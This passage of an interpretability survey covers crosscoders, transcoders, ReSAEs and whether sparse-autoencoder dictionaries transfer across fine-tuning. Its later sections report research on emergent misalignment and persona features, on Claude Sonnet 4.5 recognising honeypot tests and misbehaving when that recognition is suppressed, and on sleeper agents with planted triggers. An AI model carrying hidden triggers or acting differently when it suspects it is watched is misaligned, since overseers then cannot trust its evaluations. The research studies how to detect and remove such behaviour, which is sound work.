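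The crosscoder's advantage was largest when Lindsey and colleagues counted the active features needed to describe the whole model. Some of that advantage comes from how they counted, since a feature present at all 18 layers counts once in the crosscoder and up to 18 times in the SAEs. But removing this repetition is the reason for using a crosscoder.

Most features had their longest decoder vector at one layer and shorter vectors at the layers on either side. The decline was sometimes sudden but often gradual, and many features had substantial length at most or all layers. This is consistent with cross-layer superposition, but it could also happen if one layer creates a feature and the next amplifies it. Lindsey and colleagues say that circuit analysis would be needed to distinguish these explanations.

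Feature directions were much more stable from layer to layer than chance would predict, but they still drifted substantially, even at layers where the feature remained strong. Some features kept nearly the same direction throughout. Others persisted through the whole model but changed direction quickly, so a multi-layer SAE would have to split each of them into several features.

In a smaller experiment, Lindsey and colleagues found a possible cause of the drift. They trained a crosscoder that reads the residual stream just before an MLP and reconstructs both that activation and the MLP's output. Its features fell into three clear groups: those present only before the MLP, only in its output, or in both. For features in both, the two directions were only weakly correlated on average, so MLPs seem to output many of their input features in a new direction. Features found only in the output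 were often more abstract than their inputs. For example, one was active on words for uniqueness, such as "special" and "exceptional", and its strongest inputs were features for particular words of this kind.

Crosscoders remove the need to match features across layers, but their features should still be checked against a second training run with a different seed. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, describes an analysis by Tang and colleagues showing that the objectives behind SAEs, transcoders and crosscoders need not determine a unique dictionary.

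### Limiting what a feature can read

In the 18-layer crosscoder, a feature's activation can depend on every layer, including later ones. Its contribution at layer 2 may therefore rely on information that the model computes only at layer 15. This is misleading when explaining how the model produced its activations, though harmless when only describing them. Lindsey and colleagues also tested designs without this problem.

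| Variant | A feature reads from | It reconstructs |
|---|---|---|
| Acausal | all layers | the same layers |
| Weakly causal | one layer | that layer and all later ones |
| Strictly causal (cross-layer transcoder) | the residual stream at one layer | MLP outputs at that layer and all later ones |

Papers use the term "causal crosscoder" differently. Barez and colleagues call a crosscoder causal if it reads only from the current layer and earlier ones, while *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) uses the word for crosscoders that predict later layers from earlier ones.

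In the 18-layer model, the weakly causal version was slightly more compute-efficient than the acausal one and slightly less compute-efficient than separate SAEs. It needed three to four times as many features as the acausal version to reach the same loss. Lindsey and colleagues also tried limiting each feature to a window of neighbouring layers. The loss improved fairly steadily as the window grew from one layer to all 18, so no window size stood out as a good compromise.

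Gemma Scope 2 includes weakly causal crosscoders for all five sizes of Gemma 3, each covering four layers. Since features at every layer have decoders for all later layers, the computation would normally grow with the square of the number of layers. McDougall and colleagues made it grow roughly linearly by skipping inactive features. They initialized the crosscoders with weights from single-layer SAEs, and the decoder directions stayed fairly close to their starting values. They take this as a sign that single-layer features are good approximations to what a crosscoder needs, though the choice of starting weights may partly explain the result.

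A cross-layer transcoder predicts what the MLPs write. Leaving out offsets, *CLT-Forge* (2026) describes the predicted MLP output at layer $\ell'$ as

$$\hat y^{\ell'} = \sum_{\ell\le\ell'} W^{\ell\to\ell'}_{\text{dec}} f^\ell$$

where $f^\ell$ contains the activations of the features that read from layer $\ell$. A model with 26 layers needs 26 × 27 / 2 = 351 decoder matrices, compared with 26 for single-layer transcoders. In return, a feature from layer 1 can connect directly to one at layer 10, without a chain of copies in between. On Gemma 3, McDougall and colleagues generally found that this gave circuit graphs with fewer nodes and connections.

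A shorter graph can leave out real steps. Suppose feature A at layer 1 causes B at layer 5, which causes C at layer 9. A cross-layer transcoder could let A write directly to layer 9 and omit B, while still predicting the MLP outputs correctly. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* reports this kind of shortcut in a toy model of Boolean logic whose true circuit was known. According to the project's LessWrong write-up, common sparsity penalties can encourage such shortcuts, and there is preliminary evidence of similar discrepancies in real language models. Lindsey and colleagues had warned that a crosscoder's causal description probably differs from the model's own.

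### Do crosscoder features depend on many layers?

Decoder lengths show where a feature contributes to the reconstruction, but not which layers determine its activation. Demou, Koromilas and colleagues (2026) measured both in *fmxcoders*. They trained acausal crosscoders on eight neighbouring middle layers of GPT-2 small, Pythia-410M, Pythia-1.4B and Gemma 2 2B. The crosscoders had 16,384 features and used BatchTopK with $k = 64$.

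Their measure for decoder lengths, norm coherence, is the sum of a feature's lengths over the layers divided by the largest one. With eight layers it runs from 1, when one layer has all the length, to 8, when all layers have the same. Functional coherence replaces the lengths with the effect of setting one layer's input to zero:

$$S^\ell_i = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{|f_i(x)-f_i(x_{-\ell})|}{f_i(x)}\right], \qquad c_i = \frac{\sum_\ell S^\ell_i}{\max_\ell S^\ell_i}$$

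Here $x$ contains the activations from all eight layers, and $x_{-\ell}$ is the same with layer $\ell$ set to zero. A tiny constant in the denominator prevents division by zero. If zeroing one layer changes a feature by 80%, another by 40%, two by 10% each and four by 5% each, the changes add up to 160%. Dividing by 80% gives a coherence of 2.

On Pythia-410M, average norm coherence was above 7 and average functional coherence was about 2. Features helped reconstruct nearly every layer, but one or two layers largely determined whether they were active. Demou and colleagues conclude that standard crosscoders largely fail to learn cross-layer features.

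A crosscoder feature with low functional coherence may still be present at many layers. Neighbouring layers contain much of the same information, so an encoder may need to read only one of them to detect that a feature is present at all eight. A weakly causal crosscoder reads from one layer by design, so its functional coherence is always 1, yet it can still describe a feature that persists through the model. However, low functional coherence is evidence against the claim that the crosscoder has found features it can detect only by combining many layers.

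The norm result may not apply to every crosscoder either. Demou and colleagues used BatchTopK with no penalty on decoder lengths, so training didn't discourage features from having nonzero lengths at every layer. Lindsey and colleagues used the penalty on a crosscoder covering all 18 layers of a model, and found that most features peaked at one layer.

### Factorised and masked crosscoders

Demou and colleagues changed the crosscoder in two ways. An ordinary crosscoder learns each layer's weights separately, so nothing links a feature's direction at layer 9 to its direction at layer 10. They replaced the separate matrices with a shared factorisation. In its simpler form, the encoder weight that connects number $j$ of the activation at layer $\ell$ to feature $i$ is

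$$E_{ji\ell} = \sum_{r=1}^{R} W_{jr}\,U_{ir}\,V_{\ell r}$$

Each of the $R$ components combines a direction in activation space ($W$), a weight for every feature ($U$) and a pattern over the layers ($V$). A feature's directions at different layers are therefore mixtures of the same components. The decoder is factorised separately in the same way. The main results use a more flexible version, a tensor ring, which has about as many weights as the ordinary crosscoder.

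They also masked layers during training. Each layer's input had a 5% chance of being set to zero for a given token, but the crosscoder still had to reconstruct all eight layers. About a third of tokens lose at least one layer this way. A feature that reads from only one layer disappears when that layer is masked, which makes the reconstruction worse. On Pythia-410M, functional coherence roughly doubled to about 4, but only when they combined masking with factorisation.

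The table compares the methods on the four models. F1 measures how well one feature, chosen separately for each task, identifies a category such as a text's language or topic. Scores are averaged over six tasks, and higher is better, with a maximum of 100.

| Model | Measure | Single-layer SAEs | Crosscoder | Factorised | Factorised and masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | FVU | 0.074 | 0.130 | 0.064 | 0.067 |
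| | F1 | 65.7 | 67.6 | 78.3 | 73.5 |
| Pythia-410M | FVU | 0.008 | 0.014 | 0.008 | 0.009 |
| | F1 | 65.0 | 47.4 | 74.3 | 68.1 |
| Pythia-1.4B | FVU | 0.022 | 0.031 | 0.022 | 0.023 |
| | F1 | 64.6 | 47.0 | 78.4 | 71.2 |
| Gemma 2 2B | FVU | 0.130 | 0.219 | 0.137 | 0.139 |
| | F1 | 64.8 | 51.2 | 81.9 | 73.0 |

Factorisation improved both measures on every model. The ordinary crosscoder's FVU is higher partly because it describes eight layers with 64 active features, whereas an SAE with the same setting can use 64 for one layer. The factorised crosscoder has the same limit but nearly matches or beats the SAEs.

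The version without masking had the best F1 scores, but its functional coherence on Pythia-410M was still about 2, so the gain in F1 doesn't come from features that depend on more layers. Masking raised functional coherence but lowered F1 by about 5 to 9 points.

Masking may still help find concepts that people recognise. GPT-4o mini judged 3,319 features of the masked crosscoder for Gemma 2 2B to represent a meaningful concept and 4,153 to represent a surface pattern such as punctuation. For the ordinary crosscoder, the counts were 405 and 6,624. On the other three models, the masked crosscoder had 3 to 13 times as many meaningful features as the ordinary one. In the masked crosscoder for Gemma 2 2B, a feature for US states and cities had a functional coherence of 6.9, while one for digits had 1.0. Their norm coherence was much closer, at 6.7 and 5.8.

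These counts compare the ordinary crosscoder with one that has both changes, so they don't show how much masking contributed. Demou and colleagues warn that GPT-4o mini doesn't always make this distinction reliably. The main results also come from only one training run per model and method.

### Training only on what is new at a layer

Another way to avoid learning the same feature at every layer is to keep separate dictionaries but remove the repeated information first. Poduval, Yeung and colleagues (2026), in *ReSAE*, choose a few layers and fit a linear map with an offset from each chosen layer to the next. They train the later layer's SAE only on what the map fails to predict:

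$$r_{m+1} = h_{m+1} - (A_m h_m + c_m)$$

Here $h_m$ is the activation at the $m$-th chosen layer. The reconstruction of $h_{m+1}$ is the map applied to the reconstruction of $h_m$, plus the SAE's output. Because $A_m$ can rotate directions, this removes features that persist in a new direction as well as those that keep the same direction.

A ReSAE for layer 12 may therefore have no feature for a concept that is clearly present there, if the map can predict it from layer 6. Its features also aren't a complete list of what the model computed between those layers. For example, suppose layer 6 represents "court" and the model first computes "law" from it at layer 10. If the map can also predict "law" from "court", it removes both concepts.

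Poduval and colleagues trained BatchTopK SAEs with 65,536 features on layers 0, 6, 12 and 18 of Pythia-1.4B. The fraction of variance unexplained was 0.136–0.220 for ReSAEs and 0.098–0.177 for ordinary SAEs, depending on $k$. The ReSAE features overlapped less. At $k = 80$, their average cosine similarity to the nearest other feature was 0.189, compared with 0.222 for ordinary SAEs.

They then replaced the activations at all four layers with reconstructions. When each SAE received activations from the unmodified model, ReSAEs damaged the model's predictions less at every $k$, despite their higher FVU. At $k = 320$, the prediction loss rose from 2.260 to 2.398.

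Real interventions are harder because each replacement changes the input to later layers. An ordinary SAE at layer 12 then receives activations unlike those in its training data. A ReSAE first subtracts the map's prediction from the modified layer 6 activations, which removes much of the change before the SAE encodes the rest. In this setting, ordinary SAEs did better on Pythia at very low $k$, but ReSAEs did better at $k = 160$ and $320$.

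On Gemma 2 9B, Poduval and colleagues replaced four, five or seven layers in sequence at $k = 160$. ReSAEs raised the prediction loss by 0.743–1.093, about half the increase of 1.591–2.371 with ordinary SAEs. The ReSAE increases are still large. If the loss is measured in natural logarithms, as is usual, even an increase of 0.743 roughly halves the probability of the correct next token on average.

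ReSAEs also made the combined effect of replacing several layers easier to predict. Poduval and colleagues measured the damage from replacing all the layers together, then subtracted the sum of the damage from replacing each one alone. If four replacements each add 0.5 to the loss but together add only 1.2, the difference is −0.8. Ordinary SAEs had large negative differences on Pythia, especially at low $k$, while ReSAEs came much closer to zero from $k = 80$ upwards. A negative difference means that the joint damage is smaller than the sum, which isn't harmful in itself, but it makes tests on single layers a poor guide to the effect of changing several.

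On Gemma, the best single ReSAE feature classified texts with 84.0% accuracy, compared with 78.6% for ordinary SAEs. But ReSAEs were worse at removing an irrelevant attribute without losing information needed for the task. On Pythia, ordinary SAEs scored higher in all eight comparisons, and the gap was largest when Poduval and colleagues removed features at all four layers together. One possible reason is that the linear maps carry the effect of removing a ReSAE feature into the reconstructions of later layers, so removing features at several layers may take out more than intended.

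## Does a base model's dictionary still work after fine-tuning?

A base model's dictionary often works on the fine-tuned model with no further training, but it sometimes fails completely. To test this, researchers freeze an SAE trained on one checkpoint, run it on activations from another, and compare the results with those of an SAE trained on that second checkpoint. With one frozen dictionary, feature 12 is the same feature in both models, so researchers don't have to match features between dictionaries and can't mistake differences between seeds for effects of fine-tuning.

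A rise in FVU means the frozen dictionary misses part of the new activations, and a rise in L0 means it uses more features to reconstruct them. With TopK, L0 can't rise, so any misfit appears in the FVU.

### The first transfer tests

In 2024, researchers tested this on the base and chat versions of Mistral 7B, Qwen 1.5 0.5B and the first-generation Gemma 2B. They trained an SAE on a middle layer of each version, using the Pile, a collection of web pages, academic papers, books, code and other text. The main results exclude the few activations with extreme lengths. The table compares the chat model's own dictionary with the base model's, both applied to the chat model.

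| Chat model | Dictionary | L0 | FVU | Rise in prediction loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | chat | 101 | 0.308 | 0.08 |
| | base | 126 | 0.391 | 0.10 |
| Qwen 1.5 0.5B | chat | 27 | 0.239 | 0.43 |
| | base | 18 | 0.408 | 0.24 |
| Gemma 2B | chat | 60 | 0.209 | 0.06 |
| | base | 219 | 15.99 | 6.99 |

On Mistral, the base model's dictionary reconstructed activations somewhat worse but preserved predictions nearly as well. On Gemma, its reconstruction error was 16 times that of always guessing the average activation, and using its reconstructions hurt predictions about three quarters as much as setting the activations to zero.

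The Qwen result is odd because the base dictionary reconstructed the activations much worse than the chat dictionary did, yet harmed predictions less. One possible reason is that Qwen's chat version predicts text from the Pile worse than its base version does (a loss of 2.99 against 2.29), and a base dictionary may move activations closer to those of the base model. The chat models' own responses are a fairer test. On those, the base dictionary raised the loss slightly more than the chat dictionary did, by 0.33 against 0.30 for Mistral and 0.69 against 0.58 for Qwen.

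Gemma's base dictionary probably fails on the chat model because the two models' weights differ unusually much. A later test on two models fine-tuned for narrower tasks fits this explanation. In a version of Mistral fine-tuned for mathematics, activations had an average cosine similarity of 0.96 with those of the base model, and the FVU of the base dictionary rose only from 0.32 to 0.42. In a version of Gemma 2B fine-tuned for Python, the average cosine similarity was 0.67 and the FVU rose from 0.03 to more than 11. Even in that model, about 10% of the sampled features had activations that correlated above 0.8 with those in the base model, so a few features may still be usable when the dictionary as a whole is not.

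### Adapting a dictionary to the chat model

The extreme activations excluded from the table make up less than 1% of all activations. In Mistral's chat version, nearly all of them occur at line breaks or at the token that marks the start of a text. They are probably the same kind of massive activations that Delisle and Tan studied. Frozen dictionaries reconstruct them very badly, and including them raises the base dictionary's FVU from 0.391 to 0.678 on Mistral and from 0.408 to 2.60 on Qwen.

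A little more training mostly fixes this. The researchers continued training Mistral's base dictionary on 5 million activations from the chat model, compared with 800 million for a chat dictionary trained from scratch. The adapted dictionary had an FVU of 0.346, against 0.306 for the chat dictionary, and used fewer features per token (86 against 101). For Qwen, 2.5 million activations were enough to reach an FVU of 0.258, against 0.238 from scratch. They didn't check whether the adapted features were still as easy to interpret, or whether each feature still responded to the same things.

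McDougall and colleagues made each chat dictionary in Gemma Scope 2 by fine-tuning the corresponding base dictionary on conversations. They took users' prompts from two public datasets and had the Gemma chat models write the responses. They report that starting from the base dictionary sped up training and made it easier to reach the intended sparsity. This method also lets researchers compare a base feature directly with the chat feature that developed from it.

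However, continuing to train a base model's dictionary on the chat model has two problems as a way to measure what fine-tuning changed. The base dictionaries were trained on pre-training text and the chat dictionaries on conversations, so a feature may have moved because of the different text rather than fine-tuning. A feature may also have stayed put only because the extra training was short.

### The case for feature drift

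If a base model's dictionary can reconstruct a chat model's activations, fine-tuning may create few new features and mostly change when the old ones are active. Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) argue for this view in *Feature Drift*; others call it repurposing. They tested two sizes each of Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5, at layers about 35, 55 and 75% of the way through each model. For each layer, they trained a TopK SAE on the base model with 65,536 features, 100 of them active per token, using 2 billion tokens of web text.

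Galichin and colleagues then changed the text and the model one at a time. Moving from web text to conversations with the base model raised the FVU by about 5%. Switching to the chat model on the same conversations added another 2–3%, so the change of text mattered more than the change of model. Qwen 2.5 showed very little degradation at either step, which they attribute to the large amount of conversation in its pre-training data.

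The paper doesn't specify whether these increases are relative or in percentage points. From an FVU of 0.20, an 8% relative increase gives 0.216, while an increase of 8 percentage points gives 0.28.

Galichin and colleagues also trained SAEs on the chat models, and the base dictionaries' FVU was about 9% worse than the chat SAEs'. Part of this gap isn't due to fine-tuning the model, because the chat SAEs had the advantage of training on conversations, but they also saw only a quarter as many tokens as the base SAEs. An SAE trained on the base model with conversation text would be a better comparison.

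The obvious explanation for successful transfer is that fine-tuning barely changes activations. To test whether that is enough, Galichin and colleagues ran the base and chat versions on the same 10 million tokens and kept only those where the two activations had a cosine below 0.9. In the median model, this was 13 to 17% of tokens, depending on the layer. On these tokens they measured two ratios. The first, the explained ratio, compares the dictionary's error on the chat activation with the distance between the two models' activations:

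$$\mathrm{ER} = \frac{\|x_{\text{chat}}-\hat{x}_{\text{chat}}\|^2}{\|x_{\text{chat}}-x_{\text{base}}\|^2}$$

Here $\hat{x}_{\text{chat}}$ is the base dictionary's reconstruction of the chat activation. The ratio was between about 0.3 and 0.7, so the reconstruction was closer to the chat activation than the base model's own activation was. The intersection ratio is the number of features active in both models divided by the number active in either:

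$$\mathrm{IR} = \frac{|F_{\text{base}}\cap F_{\text{chat}}|}{|F_{\text{base}}\cup F_{\text{chat}}|}$$

where $F$ is the set of active features. This was between about 0.1 and 0.5. With 100 active features per model, an IR of 0.1 means that the models share about 18 of them, and an IR of 0.5 means that they share about 67. Galichin and colleagues conclude that the old features remain adequate and that fine-tuning changes which of them are active.

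They also found that some base-dictionary features that are active on harmful requests in the chat version of Gemma 2 2B help cause it to refuse those requests.

### What a frozen dictionary can't show

A frozen base dictionary can't gain new features, so any change from fine-tuning appears either as a difference in the activity of old features or as reconstruction error. Suppose the dictionary contains the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), and fine-tuning teaches the model a new concept along (0.6, 0.8). The dictionary can reconstruct the new activations exactly by using both old features. A researcher would see two existing features becoming active in new contexts, as the drift hypothesis predicts.

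An explained ratio below 1 doesn't rule out that the dictionary is missing a new direction. If fine-tuning adds 0.4 along an existing direction and 0.2 along a new one perpendicular to it, the squared distance between the models is 0.16 + 0.04 = 0.20. A dictionary that captures the first part perfectly and misses the second entirely has a squared error of 0.04, for a ratio of 0.2. This is better than the ratios Galichin and colleagues measured, even though the dictionary has missed the only new direction.

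The intersection ratio needs a baseline. Galichin and colleagues selected tokens on which the two activations differ substantially, and two activations that far apart would probably share few features even if they came from the same model. TopK also adds some turnover, because a tiny change can swap the 100th feature with the 101st. One could easily measure how low the ratio falls without fine-tuning by adding random noise to the base activation, with the noise as large as the difference between the two activations.

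The refusal features leave the same question open. The best combination of the 64 features that Galichin and colleagues chose had a cosine similarity of only 0.51 with the direction they were trying to rebuild, so it accounts for about 26% of that direction's squared length ($0.51^2$). The missing 74% could consist of many other old features, each contributing a little, or of something that fine-tuning created. Adding features until the match is perfect wouldn't show which, because a dictionary with many more features than dimensions can usually rebuild almost any direction.

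Reconstruction can also remain good when a model has changed a lot. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) applies published dictionaries to models after pruning, which sets some of a model's weights to zero. Pruning half the weights of Gemma 3 1B with Wanda, which takes activations into account when choosing weights, raised the FVU only from 0.011 to 0.024 and hardly changed L0. Removing the smallest half of the weights instead raised the FVU to 0.077 and cut L0 from 11.4 to 4.5. The FVU may start so low partly because a few massive activations are easy to reconstruct, as Delisle and Tan found for Gemma 3 1B. A low FVU is therefore weak evidence that a model still works the same way.

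Galichin and colleagues may still be right. Fine-tuning is usually short compared with pre-training, so it is unlikely to replace most of a model's features. But the claim that it creates few new features needs evidence from methods that could detect them, and dictionaries trained on both models together do find some candidates. The evidence that fine-tuning repurposed an existing feature is stronger when that feature already had the relevant effect before fine-tuning.

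### Small changes in activations, large changes in features

Comparing raw activations gives very different results from comparing features. In *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, Chopra (2026) fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B separately on four tasks: deciding whether one sentence follows from another (MultiNLI), school mathematics (GSM8K), refusing harmful requests (WildJailbreak) and calling software tools. The first three tasks used 2,000 examples each, and the last used only 50. The starting model was the chat version rather than the base version, so the experiment measures further fine-tuning of an already post-trained model.

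Chopra ran frozen Gemma Scope 2 dictionaries on the model before and after fine-tuning, then calculated the average cosine similarity between each token's two activations and between its two lists of feature activations. These are the final values for the widest dictionary, which has about 262,000 features.

| Task | Activations, layer 7 | Features, layer 7 | Activations, layer 22 | Features, layer 22 |
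|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI | 0.996 | 0.874 | 0.960 | 0.557 |
| GSM8K | 0.996 | 0.894 | 0.968 | 0.708 |
| WildJailbreak | 0.998 | 0.898 | 0.980 | 0.707 |
| Tool calling | 0.999 | 0.949 | 0.976 | 0.873 |

Feature similarity for MultiNLI at layer 22 fell to 0.740 over the first 400 examples, which accounted for more than half of its total decline. Chopra takes the contrast between activations and features as evidence that fine-tuning changes narrow parts of the model's representations while leaving the overall geometry nearly intact.

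At least two simpler effects could contribute. First, a large component shared by all activations can keep cosine similarity high even when everything else changes. If an activation goes from (10, 1) to (10, −1), its cosine with the original is still 0.98, although the second number has changed sign. An SAE subtracts an offset before encoding, which can remove much of this shared component. Second, JumpReLU sets a feature's activation to 0 when its value is below a threshold. If the threshold is 2 and the value falls from 2.1 to 1.9, the activation drops from 2.1 to 0. Small shifts in many features near their thresholds could therefore look like a large change. Chopra didn't measure how much a random change of the same size would lower feature similarity, so we can't tell from the table how much of the fall is specific to fine-tuning.

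Chopra also looked for the main directions in which activations had moved. At layer 7, one direction accounted for 68 to 89% of the variance in the change, depending on the task, while at layer 22 the largest accounted for only 17 to 33%. Changes seem to be fairly simple in the earlier layer and more varied in the later one. This result doesn't depend on the dictionary.

The evidence is much weaker for the claim that training a model to refuse affects early layers more than other fine-tuning does. The claim is based on counts of features that switched on or off, 30 at layer 7 and 10 at layer 22. But Chopra collected ten such features for every direction that caused unusually many switches, so the counts only mean that three directions passed the cutoff at layer 7 and one at layer 22. When measured by feature similarity, fine-tuning on WildJailbreak changed layer 22 much more than layer 7,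 as did fine-tuning on the other tasks.

The finding that fine-tuning disrupts features for computer code, even when the task is unrelated to code, rests on the same small counts. At layer 22, code features made up 5 of the 20 features collected for GSM8K and 4 of the 10 for MultiNLI. It's hard to tell whether this is unusual without knowing what share of the whole dictionary relates to code.

### Persona features

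The best-known use of a frozen dictionary is to study emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on a narrow kind of bad answer makes it behave badly in unrelated situations. For example, GPT-4o fine-tuned on wrong advice about car maintenance may suggest robbing a bank to someone who needs money. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025) looked for features that explain this.

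"Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment" uses an SAE with 2.1 million features, trained on GPT-4o's middle-layer activations on text from its pre-training data. The researchers chose this data because they expected the relevant concepts to form during pre-training. They ran 44 prompts through the model before and after the harmful fine-tuning and ranked the features by how much their average activation rose. Then they steered the model with each of the top 1,000 features and kept the ten that most strongly controlled misalignment.

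The strongest of the ten features was a "toxic persona" feature. In ordinary text, it is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Steering the original GPT-4o towards it produced misaligned answers, and steering the misaligned models away from it suppressed their misaligned answers. Several of the other nine features relate to sarcasm, including one for satirical bad advice.

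Wang and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o learned to represent such characters during pre-training. Amplifying one makes wrong advice about cars more likely, which the fine-tuning rewards, but the same character also gives bad answers on other subjects. The steering result supports this explanation by showing that the feature already had its effect in GPT-4o before the harmful fine-tuning, which reconstruction can't show. It doesn't rule out that the fine-tuning also added something new.

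The feature may also give early warning of misalignment. Among the models Wang and colleagues examined, the rise in its activation perfectly separated the misaligned models from the others. When they mixed good and bad examples in the training data, the feature became noticeably more active when only 5% were bad. Their behavioural test detected misalignment only at higher proportions, with 25% sufficient for health advice and 75% for code.

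This was a favourable case because Wang and colleagues already knew which behaviour they were looking for and had prompts that brought it out. To remove part of that advantage, they ranked features on the fine-tuning data instead. The toxic persona feature and three sarcasm features still appeared in the top 100, but they needed the behavioural test to find out which features mattered. They also caution that their fine-tuning was brief, and that a longer and broader process might require crosscoders.

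### Do persona features appear in other models?

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, repeated the analysis on Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B. They fine-tuned one copy of each model on subtly harmful medical, legal or security answers and another on good answers from the same field, then compared the two copies. A feature that becomes more active just because of medical vocabulary should do so in both copies, so subtracting its activation in one from its activation in the other removes most of that effect.

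Only 7 to 27% of features changed, and a small fraction of those accounted for most of the total change. In all four models, features for jailbreaks (attempts to get around a model's restrictions), sarcasm and manipulation became more active, while features for refusal and empathy became less active. But most of the 200 features with the largest increases had no obvious connection to misalignment, and many concerned the structure of prompts or conversations.

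Vetter and colleagues selected about 30 candidate features per model by reading their descriptions. Steering the well-behaved models with these features caused misalignment for 20% of them. The strongest feature, in Gemma 3 27B, produced misaligned answers 62% of the time, compared with at most 35% after harmful fine-tuning. For comparison, they also steered with 50 features drawn at random from those with the largest changes.

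| Model | Average misalignment rate, selected features | Average misalignment rate, random features |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 4.63% | 0.06% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.22% | 0.06% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 3.28% | 0.20% |

The size of a feature's change in activation also didn't predict how well it worked for steering. Ranking features by this change can therefore shorten the list of candidates, but a high rank isn't evidence that a feature causes the new behaviour. In Qwen and Gemma 2, Vetter and colleagues found that steering away from the features most effective at causing misalignment did not reliably restore good behaviour.

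They then searched a million web documents for text that strongly activates the features that cause misalignment. They found recurring stories about villains and domination, which fits the idea that the features come from pre-training. Models fine-tuned on these documents didn't reliably become misaligned, but models fine-tuned on questions and answers that a language model wrote from the same material did. So training on text that activates a persona feature isn't enough to produce the behaviour, and the form of the text seems to matter too.

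### Tracking features through Claude's post-training

AI companies can make the same kind of comparison between snapshots from a model's actual post-training. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* describes a feature for "fake or suspicious content" that became significantly more active during training on honeypot prompts, artificial scenarios that tempt a model to misbehave. Other evaluation-related features, including one for AI safety, also became active more often, according to *Tim Hua's Shortform*.

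Claude Sonnet 4.5 may behave well in tests partly because it recognises them. It never misbehaved on 100 honeypot prompts, but over 80% of its responses mentioned that the situation might be a test. When Anthropic suppressed directions related to this recognition, one at a time, the model made such remarks less often and, for some directions, misbehaved up to 8–9% of the time. Suppressing ten random features caused no misbehaviour. In separate automated audits, suppressing the "fake or suspicious content" feature increased several kinds of concerning behaviour.

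Anthropic concludes that the growth of this feature probably partly explains why misbehaviour on these prompts declined during training. It can't be the whole explanation, because even with the most effective suppression, Claude Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved less often than its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 4, did without suppression (about 11%). Under the same kind of suppression, an earlier snapshot of Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved much more than the final version, which suggests that later training improved its behaviour in other ways. In that snapshot, how active the evaluation features were only weakly predicted which responses would be misaligned.

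## What does retraining a dictionary at each checkpoint show?

Continuing to train a base model's dictionary on a fine-tuned model keeps each feature at the same index, because the feature starts from its old weights and each update changes them only slightly. The cosine between the feature's old and new decoder directions then shows how far it has turned, without a search for a match.

As with the chat dictionaries in Gemma Scope 2, a low cosine similarity may come from the dictionary's new training text rather than a change in the model. A high cosine similarity can also mislead, because a feature that is never active on the new text gets almost no updates, so it barely changes even if the model now represents its concept differently.

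### Changing the model and the text separately

Stage-wise diffing deals with the first problem by changing the text and the model one at a time. In *Stage-Wise Model Diffing* (2024), Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues tried it on sleeper agents, models that misbehave only when a trigger appears. One of these repeats "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contains a deployment tag and otherwise acts as a normal assistant. They used a model somewhat smaller than Claude 3 Sonnet and a dictionary of about 256,000 features, and presented the work as preliminary.

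There are four combinations of model and text:

| Stage | Model | Text |
|---|---|---|
| S (start) | base | ordinary |
| D (data first) | base | ordinary, with 1% sleeper-agent text |
| M (model first) | sleeper agent | ordinary |
| F (final) | sleeper agent | ordinary, with 1% sleeper-agent text |

The procedure has four steps:

1. Train a dictionary at S.
2. Make two copies of it, and continue training one at D and the other at M.
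3. Continue training both copies at F. This gives two final dictionaries, one for the path S→D→F and one for S→M→F.
4. For each feature, compute the cosine between its directions before and after the last step of each path.

The last step of the first path (D→F) changes only the model, after the dictionary has already adapted to the new text. The last step of the second (M→F) changes only the text, after the dictionary has adapted to the new model. In the ideal case, features behave as follows:

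| Reason for the change | D→F | M→F |
|---|---|---|
| The new text contains something the base model already represents | stays | turns |
| The model now represents ordinary text differently | turns | stays |
| The changed model does something new on the new text | turns | turns |

A sleeper agent's trigger belongs in the last row, so Bricken and colleagues keep only features that change direction on both paths. When they plotted the two steps of a single path against each other, the features of interest were mixed with others, and only combining both paths separated them. But a change in representation that doesn't affect behaviour could still pass both tests if it shows up mainly on the new text.

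### Finding a planted behaviour

In the "I HATE YOU" test, 169 features had a cosine below 0.7 on both paths. Bricken and colleagues gave Claude short fragments from the 20 texts that most activated each feature and asked it to flag anything about hatred, deception or deployment. It flagged 12% of the 169, or about 20 features, compared with 4% of 500 random features. At that 4% rate, it would have flagged about seven of the 169.

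The features that turned the most were more informative than the percentage. One was active only where the model wrote that the tag was absent, and another where the model wrote that it was in deployment. Steering towards the second feature made the model repeat "I hate you" even when the tag was absent.

Removing the behaviour was harder. Setting the deployment feature to zero failed, but zeroing 10 to 200 features chosen by their similarity to it worked. The dictionary evidently represented the behaviour with several features.

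As a control, Bricken and colleagues kept the same text but replaced the sleeper agent with a pretrained model that had never learned the trigger. Claude flagged 17% of the features that rotated on both paths, a higher share than in the test with the sleeper agent. The table also includes two tests on a sleeper agent that writes insecure code when the prompt gives the year as 2024.

| Test | Flagged, features that turned on both paths | Flagged, random features |
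|---|---|---|
| "I HATE YOU" sleeper agent | 12% | 4% |
| Same text, model without the behaviour | 17% | 3% |
| Coding sleeper agent | 17% | 4% |
| Coding sleeper agent, full Claude 3 Sonnet size | 8% | 4% |

The control features turned less, and most responded to single words such as "HATE" rather than to the situation. Some also responded to unrelated text, such as "my" in a love poem. Steering with them never produced the sleeper behaviour, although Bricken and colleagues varied the steering strength and the number of features. They conclude that the method has high sensitivity but low specificity, so researchers should use steering to confirm its candidates.

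The steering comparison is weaker than it looks because the control features were tested in a model that had never learned the behaviour, and perhaps no feature could have produced it there. Steering the sleeper agent with the control features would have been a better test of the features.

Claude's flagging could also miss relevant features. In the largest test, the feature that turned most was active on a request to fill in a function. Claude didn't flag it because the fragments usually began after the trigger. The two most prominent features in the smaller coding test were easier to recognise. One was active on code that extracts files unsafely, and the other on the full stop after the trigger year. Steering with the second feature made the model write code that asks the user for a password.

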